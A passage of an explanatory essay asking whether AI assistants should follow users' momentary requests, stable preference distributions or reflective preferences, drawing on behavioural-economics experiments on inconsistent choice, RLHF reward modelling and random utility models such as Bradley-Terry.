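# Should AI assistants serve a person's stable preferences or their momentary choices?

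## What separates a momentary choice from a stable preference?

The obvious aim for AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude is to give users what they want, but one person often wants different things at different times. People choose differently on different days, change their rankings when the same question is asked in another form, and regret some of their choices. Economists and psychologists have studied this inconsistency for decades. It matters for assistants because they learn how to behave largely from people's choices and ratings.

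Suppose a student does maths homework with an assistant five evenings a week. Over four weeks, the student asks for hints on sixteen evenings and for the full worked solution on the other four. Tonight it is past eleven, one problem remains, and the student asks for the full solution.

The student is invented, but surveys show a similar tension. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 330 students in Grades 7 to 11 at three public schools in China. Asked what an AI tutor should do for a student who is stuck, 65.6% chose hints that let them continue thinking, and 3.0% chose the correct answer. In their own words, 54.9% wrote that a tutor should never give the answer directly. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports a survey of young people in the United States by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. According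 to the news site MeriTalk SLG, 62% of students used AI for homework in December 2025, up from 48% in May, and 67% said that growing use of AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking. Among high schoolers, the share with this worry rose from 55% in February to 65% in December, according to Education Week (2026).

These figures have limits. Using AI for homework can mean asking for hints, and a student may think AI harms critical thinking in general without ever regretting their own use of it. The Chinese survey recorded what students say they want, but nobody compared their answers with what they ask AI for late at night.

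### What the assistant could serve

The assistant could serve the student's present choice and write out the full solution, as asked. Even this takes some interpretation. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, tells the model to read a request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a student who types "answer to question 7" probably wants the working as well.

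The assistant could instead estimate the student's preference distribution, which is how likely this student is to choose each kind of help over repeated occasions. The student chose hints on sixteen of twenty evenings, so the estimate for hints is about 80%. If the assistant treats tonight's request as a departure from that pattern, it would start with a hint. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes a similar assistant that runs on a personal device and decides for itself when to step in. It represents each user's long-term tendencies as numbers on five dimensions and revises those numbers as it gets feedback.

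The remaining candidate is the student's reflective preference, meaning what the student would want after adequate information and thought, whether or not they have ever chosen it. Suppose the student has an exam in three weeks and won't have an assistant there. After thinking it over, they might decide that they should make an honest attempt before getting even the hints. The assistant should then ask for the student's own attempt tonight and check it. Askell and colleagues use a test of this kind for reliance on the model, which they accept where the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". They note that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but that the case changes if the person has said they want to improve. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) goes further and has a chatbot lead users through a reflective conversation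 first, on the view that people often form their preferences by thinking them through.

So one request can call for a solution, a hint or a question back to the student, depending on the target.

A stable preference is a ranking or valuation that persists across occasions and across equivalent ways of asking. It is easily confused with a reflective preference, one the person endorses after thinking it over, because both concern more than the present moment. But a person can hold a preference for years and wish they did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of an addict who prefers smoking but would prefer not to prefer it, which philosophers call a second-order preference. The student might likewise ask for hints at the same steady rate until the exam, do badly, and regret the habit. Reflection can also favor the late-night request. If the last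 problem repeats a method the student mastered a week ago, a well-informed student might well choose the solution and go to bed.

A person's goals may also stay stable while their choices change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that preferences come in layers, with some for particular actions and others for the goals behind those actions. On this view, the student could want to pass the exam just as much every evening while switching between hints and solutions.

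*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) considers six things an assistant might aim at: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. Gabriel defines informed preferences as what a person would want if they were rational and informed, which is close to a reflective preference. Interests differ because they concern what is objectively good for the person. A student who, after careful thought, would rather practise the guitar than pass maths has a reflective preference for the guitar, but an assistant aiming at the student's interests might keep encouraging them to study maths.

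Gabriel sees problems with each of these aims. An assistant that follows instructions literally can do what a person said but not what they meant. A person's behaviour can reveal preferences for things that harm them, for example because of ignorance or addiction. Aiming for informed preferences avoids some of those errors, but the assistant then has to correct the preferences it observes, and it can't learn how to do that from observation alone.

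### The basic terms

A preference is a comparison of options from someone's point of view, such as a student's ranking of hints above solutions. It is usually understood as a state of mind, whereas a choice is an action. A student who prefers hints can still click on the solution by mistake, and a student can prefer one exam question to another without ever getting to choose between them.

Utility represents preferences as numbers, with the higher number going to the option the person prefers. In the simplest version, only the order matters, so scoring hints 2 and solutions 1 means the same as scoring them 90 and 3. In richer versions, the size of the gap also matters, so an economist can ask how strongly the student prefers hints. The modern number need not measure pleasure, although earlier economists thought of utility that way.

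Nobody can observe a preference directly, so researchers infer it. They infer a revealed preference from what someone chooses, such as sixteen requests for hints. A stated preference is what a person reports in words or ratings, as the students in China did. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice alone, without any mental component. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most economists did not go that far, though they continued to infer preferences from behaviour.

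Inferring preferences from choices has a known weakness, because a choice also reflects the chooser's beliefs and mistakes. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) describe a worker who puts all of her retirement savings into her employer's shares. Her choice may reflect confusion about risk rather than a taste for it, since workers in surveys rate their employer's shares, on average, as less risky than a diversified fund. A student who asks for full solutions because he believes that reading one teaches as much as working through hints may be making a similar mistake. Beshears and colleagues therefore distinguish revealed preferences from "normative" preferences, by which they mean the person's actual interests.

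Stated preferences can also be unreliable. Students can say in a survey that a tutor should never give the answer without having to go without one themselves. The students in China also received their invitations through their teachers, which may have encouraged them to say what their teachers would approve of.

### Inconsistency, disagreement and reversal

Within-person inconsistency means that the same person gives different answers to the same or an equivalent question. In a table of combined results, it can look the same as disagreement between people. If one student always wants hints and another always wants solutions, their requests together split evenly, but so do those of a single student who asks for each half the time. A developer can serve the first two students by personalising the assistant. Personalising doesn't settle what to do for the third, because both requests come from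 the same person.

The survey by Li and colleagues measures disagreement between people. Each student answered only once, so we can't tell how many of the 65.6% who chose hints would choose them again the following week.

One person's inconsistency can be random or systematic. Random variation has no fixed direction. The student is torn or misreads the menu, and so chooses one option on Tuesday and the other on Wednesday. Beshears and colleagues note that complicated options add this kind of noise because people misjudge what the options are worth. More observations help because the errors tend to cancel out.

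Systematic change pushes choices in the same direction each time, so more observations only confirm it. Defaults are a clear example. At four companies that Beshears and colleagues discuss, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined the retirement savings plan six months after hire when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. This comparison is between groups hired under different rules, so it does not show any one person switching, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to chance.

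Timing can have a similar effect, as Beshears and colleagues show with a numerical example, adapted here to homework. Suppose that working through the hints takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit the next day, and that the student gives half weight to anything that is not happening right now. When the student plans the week on Sunday, both numbers are halved, and the benefit of 3 outweighs the effort of 2. On Thursday night the effort is immediate and counts in full, so the effort of 4 outweighs the benefit of 3. Every week, the student plans to use hints and then asks for the solution. Beshears and colleagues say that such a person has "two competing sets of revealed preferences", and that we cannot tell from choices alone which set deserves the weight.

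Researchers reserve the term "preference reversal" for a narrower case, in which a person's ranking of options changes systematically when only the method of asking changes. For example, a student might pick hints when asked to choose between hints and solutions, but offer to pay more for solutions when asked to price each.

How to interpret the 80% figure for hints depends on when the student made the four requests for solutions. If they fell on scattered evenings, it is reasonable to treat them as noise. If all four came after eleven at night, the student's late-night preference looks fairly settled, and an estimate that accounts for the hour would favour giving the solution tonight. The estimate depends on which evenings the assistant counts as the same situation, and the student's requests alone do not determine that.

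### How assistants learn from people

An assistant starts as a language model, which developers train to predict the next word across a huge body of text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the standard next steps. Developers first train the model on a small set of good example answers. Then annotators, people whom a company pays or recruits to judge responses, compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one, which is easier than giving a paragraph a meaningful score.

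Developers use many such picks to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a request and a response and outputs a score. Training adjusts it until the responses that annotators picked tend to score higher. A logistic formula links the gap between two scores to the chance that an annotator picks one response over the other. The assistant then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the assistant towards responses that score well. A penalty keeps the assistant from moving too far from its earlier behaviour, where the scores become unreliable. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

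The annotator is usually not the student, so the reward model is trained on many strangers' pooled momentary choices about somebody else's homework. Rawat points out that pooling these choices is already a decision about whose preferences count. An annotator might also pick differently next week.

Many chat products also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which collect a stated preference moments after the reply. But a user can like a reply without benefiting from it. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared styles of AI explanation for people evaluating information, and the style that most improved their accuracy ranked third in their preferences.

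Clicks and continued use are signals of revealed preference. A student who returns to an AI assistant every evening may be learning a great deal or may have stopped doing homework alone, and the usage record would look the same in both cases. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that revealed preferences can be misinformed, harmful or adaptive (adjusted to what people expect to get).

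Written instructions let a person or a company set an assistant's conduct in advance. ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI added in July 2025, offers hints and questions instead of outright answers. At launch it ran on instructions written by OpenAI, according to the company's *Introducing study mode*. If a student asks for the answer anyway, ChatGPT reminds them that working it out is a better way to learn, as Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reported. The student can also turn the mode off mid-conversation, so ChatGPT follows their most recent choice, whether that was to turn the mode on or off.

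Stored memories carry a preference from one conversation into the next, sometimes into matters the person never had in mind. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) gave several models 20 scenarios in which a user faces a decision, and counted the answers that told the user which option to take without laying out the trade-off. With a neutral memory on file, at most 3% of answers did so. With a stored preference for short answers, the rate ranged from 3% to 38% depending on the model, so at the high end a remark about length also changed how much the user got to decide. Each rate is based on only 40 answers, and the memory made no visible difference at the low end.

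## How much do one person's choices vary?

A student who asks for hints on sixteen evenings and solutions on four may have had different homework or a different amount of sleep each time. To separate inconsistency from the effects of such differences, psychologists and economists ask the same person exactly the same question several times. Most of these experiments use small bets, because an experimenter can describe a bet completely and pay it out immediately.

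### Asking the same question again

Frederick Mosteller, a statistician, and Philip Nogee, a psychology student, ran an early experiment of this kind at Harvard between February and May 1949. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, ten undergraduates and five National Guardsmen received a dollar at the start of each session and then accepted or refused a series of bets. In each bet, they rolled five dice, winning a stated sum if the roll beat a poker hand on a card and losing five cents if it didn't. People accepted a bet on some occasions and refused the same bet on others. Mosteller and Nogee couldn't observe indifference directly, so they counted a person as indifferent to a bet if the person accepted it half the time.

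Twenty years later, the psychologist Amos Tversky showed people ten pairs of gambles twenty times each, with other questions in between. A large fraction of the people gave different answers to the same pair.

Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, modified Tversky's design. They gave 80 undergraduates in Los Angeles ten questions, each asking them to choose between two lotteries decided by a four-sided die. Prizes were in tokens, at 20 to the dollar. In one question, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces of the die and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. Neither is obviously better, and Agranov and Ortoleva labelled this question and three others like it "hard". The other six had a clear winner, such as 85 tokens for certain against a lottery that paid 12, 14, 16 or 96.

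In the first part, each question appeared three times, mixed in with the others, and people weren't told the questions would repeat. Ninety per cent of people changed their answer to at least one question. Nearly all the changes were on the hard questions, where 39% to 51% of people switched, compared with at most 6% on any other question.

The 90% figure exaggerates how erratic people were, since one change in ten questions was enough to count. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) counted the same data by question and found that a person gave the same answer all three times in more than 78% of cases.

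Later in the session, Agranov and Ortoleva asked seven of the questions three times in a row, after telling people that they would be repeated. Nobody could have forgotten their previous answer, yet 71% still changed their answer at least once, again almost entirely on hard questions. People took a median of seven seconds to answer a hard question the first time and two seconds for each repeat, which is about as long as it takes to move the mouse and click.

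Small prizes don't seem to explain why people switch. When Agranov and Ortoleva asked 26 Caltech students one hard question with prizes worth ten times as much, half of them switched within three consecutive answers. People also switch on questions that don't involve gambles. Of 47 students who chose three times between "$12 today and $10 in two weeks" and "$3 today and $22 in two weeks", 34% switched. Of 57 students who chose between an equal three-way split of some money and a larger but very unequal one, 42% switched.

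Agranov and Ortoleva also let people pay one token, worth five cents, for a coin flip to decide between the two lotteries. Anyone who preferred one lottery could have picked it for free, but 29% of people bought at least one flip, mostly on hard questions.

Similar behaviour occurs when much more is at stake. In *Flipping a coin*, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) studied the German clearing house for university admissions, which required applicants to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, only one of which would count. Some applicants ranked the same universities differently across their lists. In *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) report that 14% of applicants did this and that they had no strategic reason to.

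### Why people switch

Economists have three main explanations for why one person's choices vary. The person's preferences may fluctuate with mood, information or circumstances, so that each choice reflects what they want at that moment. The person may have a fixed preference but sometimes choose against it by mistake. Or they may randomise on purpose.

An assistant would have to treat these cases differently. If the student's preferences fluctuate, tonight's request is good evidence of what the student wants tonight. If the student makes mistakes, the usual request is better evidence than the latest one. If the student is mixing deliberately, the student wants the mixture.

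People can deliberately randomise their choices because of how experimenters pay them. Suppose a person answers the same question three times, picking lottery A twice and lottery B once, and the experimenter pays out one of those answers at random. The person then has a two-in-three chance of playing A. According to expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, this mixture is never worth more than the better of the two lotteries. If A is worth 10 to the person and B is worth 8, the mixture is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 8, or about 9.3, so they would do better to pick A every time.

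Mixing makes more sense for someone unsure of their own tastes. Suppose lottery A is worth 10 and lottery B is worth 4 when the person looks at them one way, but A is worth 4 and B is worth 10 when they look at them another way. A cautious person who judges each option by its worst case values both lotteries at 4. An even mixture is worth 7 either way, so this person prefers it to both. Agranov and Ortoleva's preferred model is a more formal version of this idea.

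Agranov and Ortoleva repeated questions both far apart and consecutively to test why people's choices vary. They reasoned that fluctuating preferences and mistakes would make people switch between distant repetitions but not consecutive ones, because a person's mood is unlikely to change within a few seconds and someone who has just thought a question through has no need to work it out again. They found that 23% of people switched only between distant repetitions and 6% never switched. Another 61% switched in both cases, which Agranov and Ortoleva attributed to deliberate randomising. Of those who switched on consecutive questions, 79% said they had done it on purpose, usually to spread their risk. One wrote that "some options were not clearly better, would give each a try".

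Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that the argument depends on people not forming a fresh, slightly noisy judgment each time they answer. If people do, noise alone could make them switch even between questions asked seconds apart. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that telling people about the repetitions may itself suggest that they should vary their answers. They accept that some people like to randomise when someone offers them the option, but dispute that this explains everyday inconsistency, when nobody has told people that a question will be repeated.

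Their first piece of evidence is the split between hard and easy questions. The average payouts of the two lotteries differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by between 15 and about 60 tokens in the easy ones. A small error can change a choice only when the lotteries are close in value, so if mistakes alone caused switching, it would be concentrated in the hard questions. Agranov and Ortoleva had argued that differences in value couldn't account for the pattern, but they had no questions of intermediate difficulty to check this.

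Alós-Ferrer and colleagues filled that gap with 30 new pairs of lotteries. They asked 103 students in Zurich to choose one lottery from each of 37 pairs, four times per pair, with the repetitions spread out. Students switched steadily more often as the two lotteries got closer in value to them. Afterwards, the students could choose a mixture outright by picking an urn with four balls that each stood for one of the two lotteries. A student who had been trying to create a three-to-one mixture through repeated choices should have picked one lottery three times and the other once.

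The students picked a mixed urn 945 times, but their earlier choices matched the urn in only 15% of those cases. In 581 of the 945 cases, or about 61%, the student had earlier picked the same lottery all four times.

In another of their experiments, 221 people recruited online could pay between 10 and 50 pence for a coin flip. They did so 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never did. Most of those who noticed that questions were repeated said they had tried to answer consistently, which is quite different from what the students in Los Angeles reported.

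*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney, 2026) tested whether people want the mixtures they make. In one version, 300 people used a slider to set their preferred mixture of two lotteries, for example 70% A and 30% B. Later, they set the slider again for some of these mixtures, each paired with one of the original lotteries. Someone who chose a mixture because they liked it best should now put all the weight on it. But if the 70% only meant that they leaned towards A, they should now favour A over the mixture.

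Among the cases where people had blended the lotteries, about 15% fitted a real preference for the mixture and 76% fitted a noisy preference for one of the lotteries. The 76% is weaker evidence than it seems, because a wide range of slider positions counts as a noisy preference. Adeney calculates that random settings would have fitted one between 60% and 69% of the time. The 15% is more informative, because it is lower than the 18% that random settings would have produced.

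That doesn't mean people always know what they want. In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) charged 175 students in Dalian, China, 0.10 yuan (less than two US cents) to make a choice themselves but nothing to let a computer choose at random, the reverse of the usual pricing. Most of the students (78%) left the choice to the computer at least once. Students who were unsure over a wider range of offers also tended to use the computer over a wider range, so they seem to have known when their preferences were weak.

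When people choose on separate occasions and without warning, the evidence favours noise over deliberate mixing as the explanation for their varying choices. Agranov and Ortoleva themselves wrote in 2022 that preferences vary and people make mistakes, and that the desire to randomise is an additional cause. The experiments are much less useful for distinguishing fluctuating preferences from mistakes, since both can make someone switch most often when two options are close in value.

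Adeney concludes that people are likely to be better off with the option they choose most often than with a mixture in proportion to their choices. For the student, that would mean hints every evening rather than on four evenings out of five. But this follows only if the evenings are alike and variety has no value of its own. Experimenters pay participants for a single answer so that they have no reason to want variety. Outside the laboratory people often do have a reason, and someone who orders fish on Monday and pasta on Tuesday isn't contradicting themselves.

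### When changing the question changes the answer

An assistant can average out noise, but not a preference reversal. The classic demonstration is Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They paired a safer bet with a long shot. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two pay almost exactly the same:

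- Safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95
- Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 students saw six pairs of bets, each with a safer bet and a long shot, and chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. In every pair where they had chosen the safer bet, 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot, even though someone who prefers the safer bet should want more money to part with it.

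In the second experiment, students named the most they would pay to buy each bet. In the third, 14 students played the bets for real money. They received careful individual instruction and were reminded of their earlier answers before they made a final decision. The table gives the results, and its last two columns are calculated from the proportions Lichtenstein and Slovic report.

| Experiment | Chose the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher | Reversals after choosing the safer bet | Reversals after choosing the long shot |
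|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, selling prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 12% | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, buying prices, imaginary bets | 53% | 39% | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 57% | 30% | 56% | 11% |

Careless answers would not push prices so consistently towards the long shot. In the first experiment, students chose the safer bet about half the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. They were not torn between the bets, either. They rated the strength of each choice from 1 to 4. Choices of the safer bet that they later reversed averaged 3.10, against 3.06 for those they stuck to. In the repeated-choice experiments, by contrast, people switched mostly when two options were close.

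Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute this to people approaching the two tasks differently. To price a bet, a person starts from the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, but not by enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs, supports this explanation. The larger the long shot's prize was relative to the safer bet's, the more people priced the long shot higher, but the size of the prize barely affected which bet they chose. The possible losses strongly affected choices but had no effect on prices.

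People can contradict themselves in the same way each time, as an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic recorded after one experiment shows. A student had chosen the safer bet over the long shot on three occasions, yet he had put a higher price on the long shot each time. He priced the safer bet at 400 points every time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550, so a fourth round would probably have produced the same contradiction. When asked, he said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices.

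In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that preference reversals came from flaws in the psychologists' methods, such as a lack of real incentives. They designed their experiments to remove these flaws, but the reversals persisted. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic also found reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, including for bets that lose money on average.

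A more recent suggestion is that reversals are a by-product of random choice. People's values for the long shot may be vaguer, and so more likely to come out high on a given day. Shi and colleagues tested this by measuring how random each of their 175 students was and then simulating the experiment a million times. When they used the same randomness for choosing and for pricing, the simulations reproduced neither the number of reversals nor their lopsided direction. The simulations came close only when Shi and colleagues estimated the two tasks separately. Randomness therefore plays a part, but the method of asking also has an effect.

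Owning something can also change how much a person values it. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some people a mug and asked how much money they would take for it. Others had no mug and chose between receiving one and receiving various sums of money. Both groups were deciding whether to go home with a mug or with cash. The median owner wanted $7.12, while the median person without a mug valued it at $3.12. As with the retirement plan defaults, the comparison is between different people.

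Timing can also move choices in a consistent direction, and the evidence for this does come from the same people. In *Predicting Hunger* (1998), Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked employees to choose a snack for the following week. When the day came, the employees could choose again, and many who had ordered a healthy snack took an unhealthy one instead. The student who abandons Sunday's plan on Thursday night is in a similar position.

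### What stays the same

Even so, people's choices aren't arbitrary. In the Zurich experiment, only 3 of the 103 students were perfectly consistent, but in 81% of cases, counting each student's choices on each pair of lotteries as one case, the student chose the same lottery all four times. How often students switched depended heavily on the pair. They switched on about half of Agranov and Ortoleva's hard pairs, 16% of the new pairs and 1.5% of the easy ones.

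The Zurich sessions lasted about 80 minutes each, so they can't tell us whether the students would have made the same choices a year later. Mosteller and Nogee held sessions over several months and worked out how much different sums of money were worth to every subject but one. They used these values to predict how the same people would respond to more complicated bets. The predictions were right in their general direction but less accurate than the researchers had hoped.

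People also differ fairly steadily in how much their choices vary. In their 2022 overview, Agranov and Ortoleva describe an experiment in which people made each of several decisions 20 times, some about lotteries and some in games against other players. Those who varied their answers in one kind of decision tended to vary them in the others, while some people picked the same option all 20 times. An assistant could therefore learn that a single request is a better guide to one user's stable preferences than to another's.

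Even the switching is partly predictable. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues gave the Zurich students 20 extra pairs of lotteries, once each, and used those answers to estimate how much risk each student was willing to take. They then used the estimates to calculate how close in value the two lotteries in each of the other 37 pairs would seem to each student. The closer the two lotteries were, the more often the student switched between them.

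## How do random utility models infer a preference from varying choices?

If people switch more often when two options are close in value, then how often someone switches is evidence of how much the options differ in value for that person. Random utility models make this inference precise. They split an option's value to a person into a part that stays fixed across occasions and a random part that changes. The person picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment.

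The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the idea in 1927 to explain how people compare two stimuli. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula for ranking items from paired comparisons. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 by assuming that the odds of picking A over B don't change when other options are added. The economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a practical tool for analysing data, as he recalls in Access Magazine. McFadden was thinking of tastes that differ across a population, but the same equations can describe one person's choices on many evenings.

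### From values to probabilities

Write v for the fixed part of an option's value, e for the random part and U for the total:

U(hints) = v(hints) + e(hints)

U(solution) = v(solution) + e(solution)

The student asks for hints when U(hints) is larger than U(solution). Moving the fixed parts to one side and the random parts to the other, this happens when

e(solution) − e(hints) < v(hints) − v(solution)

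The right-hand side, d, is the gap in fixed value. The chance that the student asks for hints is the chance that the difference between the two random parts falls below d. To calculate that chance, the modeller has to assume how the random parts are distributed.

Thurstone assumed the normal distribution, or bell curve. If the two random parts are independent and have the same standard deviation σ, their difference also follows a bell curve, with standard deviation √2 × σ. So

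P(hints) = Φ(d / (√2 × σ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

The Bradley-Terry formula comes from a different assumption, the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that engineers use for things like the highest flood of the year. In its standard form, the chance that a Gumbel variable falls below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives the result for any number of options. With two options, the calculation takes three steps:

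1. Suppose the random part for hints happens to equal x. The student asks for hints if the random part for the solution is below x + d, which has probability exp(−exp(−(x + d))). Writing k for exp(−d), this is exp(−k × exp(−x)).
2. Multiply by how likely x is, which for a Gumbel variable is exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)). The product is exp(−x) × exp(−(1 + k) × exp(−x)), and the chance of hints is the total area under this curve.
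3. Substitute t for exp(−x). The area becomes that under exp(−(1 + k) × t) from t = 0 upwards, which is 1 / (1 + k).

Putting exp(−d) back in place of k gives the logistic formula:

P(hints) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) = exp(v(hints)) / (exp(v(hints)) + exp(v(solution)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and developers use the same formula to train reward models.

### What fifteen evenings out of twenty reveal

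If a second student asks for hints on fifteen of twenty evenings and for the full solution on the other five, the odds of hints are 3 to 1. In the logistic formula the odds equal exp(d), so d is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.10.

That estimate is rough because it comes from only twenty evenings. A 95% confidence interval for the student's long-run share of hints runs from about 53% to 89%, so the gap could be anywhere between about 0.1 and 2.1.

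The 1.10 is also measured in units of noise. If the random parts are s times as large as in the standard Gumbel distribution, the formula becomes

P(hints) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d / s))

and the student's choices only give d / s. As Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, multiplying the values and the noise by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. One student might care a great deal about getting hints but be easily swayed by tiredness, with a gap of 11 and a noise scale of 10. Another might barely care but judge steadily, with a gap of 1.1 and a noise scale of 1. Both ask for hints 75% of the time. An assistant that sees one user pick hints 95% of the time and another 75% can't conclude that the first cares more about it.

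Even the direction of the preference depends on an assumption. Both the normal and the logistic model assume that the noise in the difference is symmetric, so it pushes the student towards hints as often and as hard as towards the solution. Without some assumption like this, we cannot tell from choice frequencies which option has the higher average value. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, describe this as well known to specialists but rarely stated.

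The option a person chooses more often can have the lower average value to them. Suppose the student finds hints better by 1 unit on fifteen evenings and the solution better by 4 units on the other five. The hints' advantage totals 15 units and the solution's totals 20, so the solution is worth more on average even though the student asks for it only a quarter of the time. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer give a similar example with money. A person chooses between 1 for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of 20, and their appetite for risk varies evenly from cautious to bold. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, but the gamble has the higher average value to them because they like it much more on bold days than they dislike it on cautious ones.

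### How well anyone could predict the student

An assistant that offers hints every evening matches the student's request on fifteen evenings out of twenty, or 75%. If it instead copied the student's own mixture, offering hints at random three times out of four, it would match only 62.5% of the time on average. The assistant and the student would both choose hints with probability 0.75 × 0.75 and both choose the solution with probability 0.25 × 0.25, and 62.5% is the sum.

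The same reasoning sets a limit on any predictor. Let p be the chance that the student wants hints on a given evening and q the chance that the assistant offers them. The chance of a match is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + q(2p − 1)

When p is above one half, the probability of a match rises steadily with q, so the assistant does best by always offering hints, which match with probability p. When p is below one half, it should always offer the solution. If the assistant can't tell the evenings apart, the highest probability of a match it can reach is the larger of p and 1 − p, however much data it has.

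The 62.5% is also how often the student would make the same choice on two random evenings, if each evening has the same 75% chance of hints. So an assistant can predict someone's choice better than their own previous answer does, even when their answers to a repeated question are inconsistent.

More information about the evenings can raise the limit. Suppose the five requests for solutions came on the only five nights before a deadline. A rule that gives solutions on those nights and hints otherwise matches all twenty requests. If the student instead asked for solutions on four of the five deadline nights and on one of the other fifteen evenings, the same rule would match eighteen, or 90%. In general, the limit is the probability of the more likely request in each situation the assistant can distinguish, averaged by how often each situation occurs. Nobody can predict the variation that remains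 after the assistant has used everything it could know.

A perfect match can also happen by chance. There are 15,504 ways to pick five evenings out of twenty, so a chance match would be very unlikely if the assistant had planned to test deadlines from the start. The match would be much weaker evidence if the assistant had first searched through thousands of facts about each evening, such as the weather, the subject and the student's last message.

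### What the random part stands for

Even if the model predicts that the student will ask for a solution, whether the assistant should give one depends on what the random part of the value represents. It could represent mistakes or real changes in what the student wants, and the equations are the same either way.

If the random part represents mistakes, only the fixed part counts towards the student's welfare, so the assistant should correct or at least question a request for the solution. If the random part represents changing wants, both parts count, and the assistant should follow the request.

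The value of following every request depends on whether the random part of the student's choices is a mistake or a real want. In this example, the solution has a fixed value of 0 and hints have a fixed value of 1.10. If the random part is a mistake, following every request yields 1.10 on three evenings out of four and 0 on the fourth. If it is a real want, following every request always gives the student the better option for that evening. With Gumbel noise, that option is worth an average of ln(exp(1.10) + exp(0)), or about 1.39, leaving out a constant that also applies to always giving hints.

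| What the random part represents | Average value of following each request | Average value of always giving hints |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 0.82 | 1.10 |
| Changing wants | 1.39 | 1.10 |

Following the requests loses about 0.27 units an evening if the varying choices are mistakes and gains about 0.29 if they reflect changing wants. These amounts are almost equal, so an assistant that has only the record of choices and thinks both explanations equally likely has almost no reason to prefer either policy. The repeated-choice experiments don't help much, since they can't easily separate mistakes from changing wants.

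If both the gap and the noise are small compared with other things the student cares about, hints and solutions are nearly equal in value, and the assistant might as well do what it was asked. The assistant can't tell this from the choice frequencies alone, because they only give the gap relative to the noise. It would need another measure, such as whether the student would accept the other kind of help to save ten seconds of waiting.

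### Moods that don't add up to a ranking

The derivations above also assume that the random parts of different options are independent, which is often unrealistic. Suppose an app adds a second button that gives the same full solution in a different typeface. The logistic model gives hints three times the weight of each solution button, so it predicts that the student will now choose hints 3/5 of the time, or 60%, down from 75%. But a duplicate button gives the student no reason to want hints less. A mood that makes one solution button attractive makes the other just as attractive, so their random parts are correlated. Economists call this the red bus–blue bus problem, after an example with two buses that are identical except for color.

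Moods can also leave a person without any overall ranking. Suppose the student can choose hints, a worked example of a similar problem, or the full solution, and is in one of three equally common moods each evening.

| Mood | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Hints | Worked example | Full solution |
| Tired | Worked example | Full solution | Hints |
| Rushed | Full solution | Hints | Worked example |

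The student prefers hints to the worked example when fresh or rushed, the worked example to the full solution when fresh or tired, and the full solution to hints when tired or rushed. Each preference holds two thirds of the time, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

The student has a definite preference distribution, with a clear ranking in each mood, but no single ranking summarises it. The same thing can happen when three voters hold these three rankings, a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet formalised in the eighteenth century.

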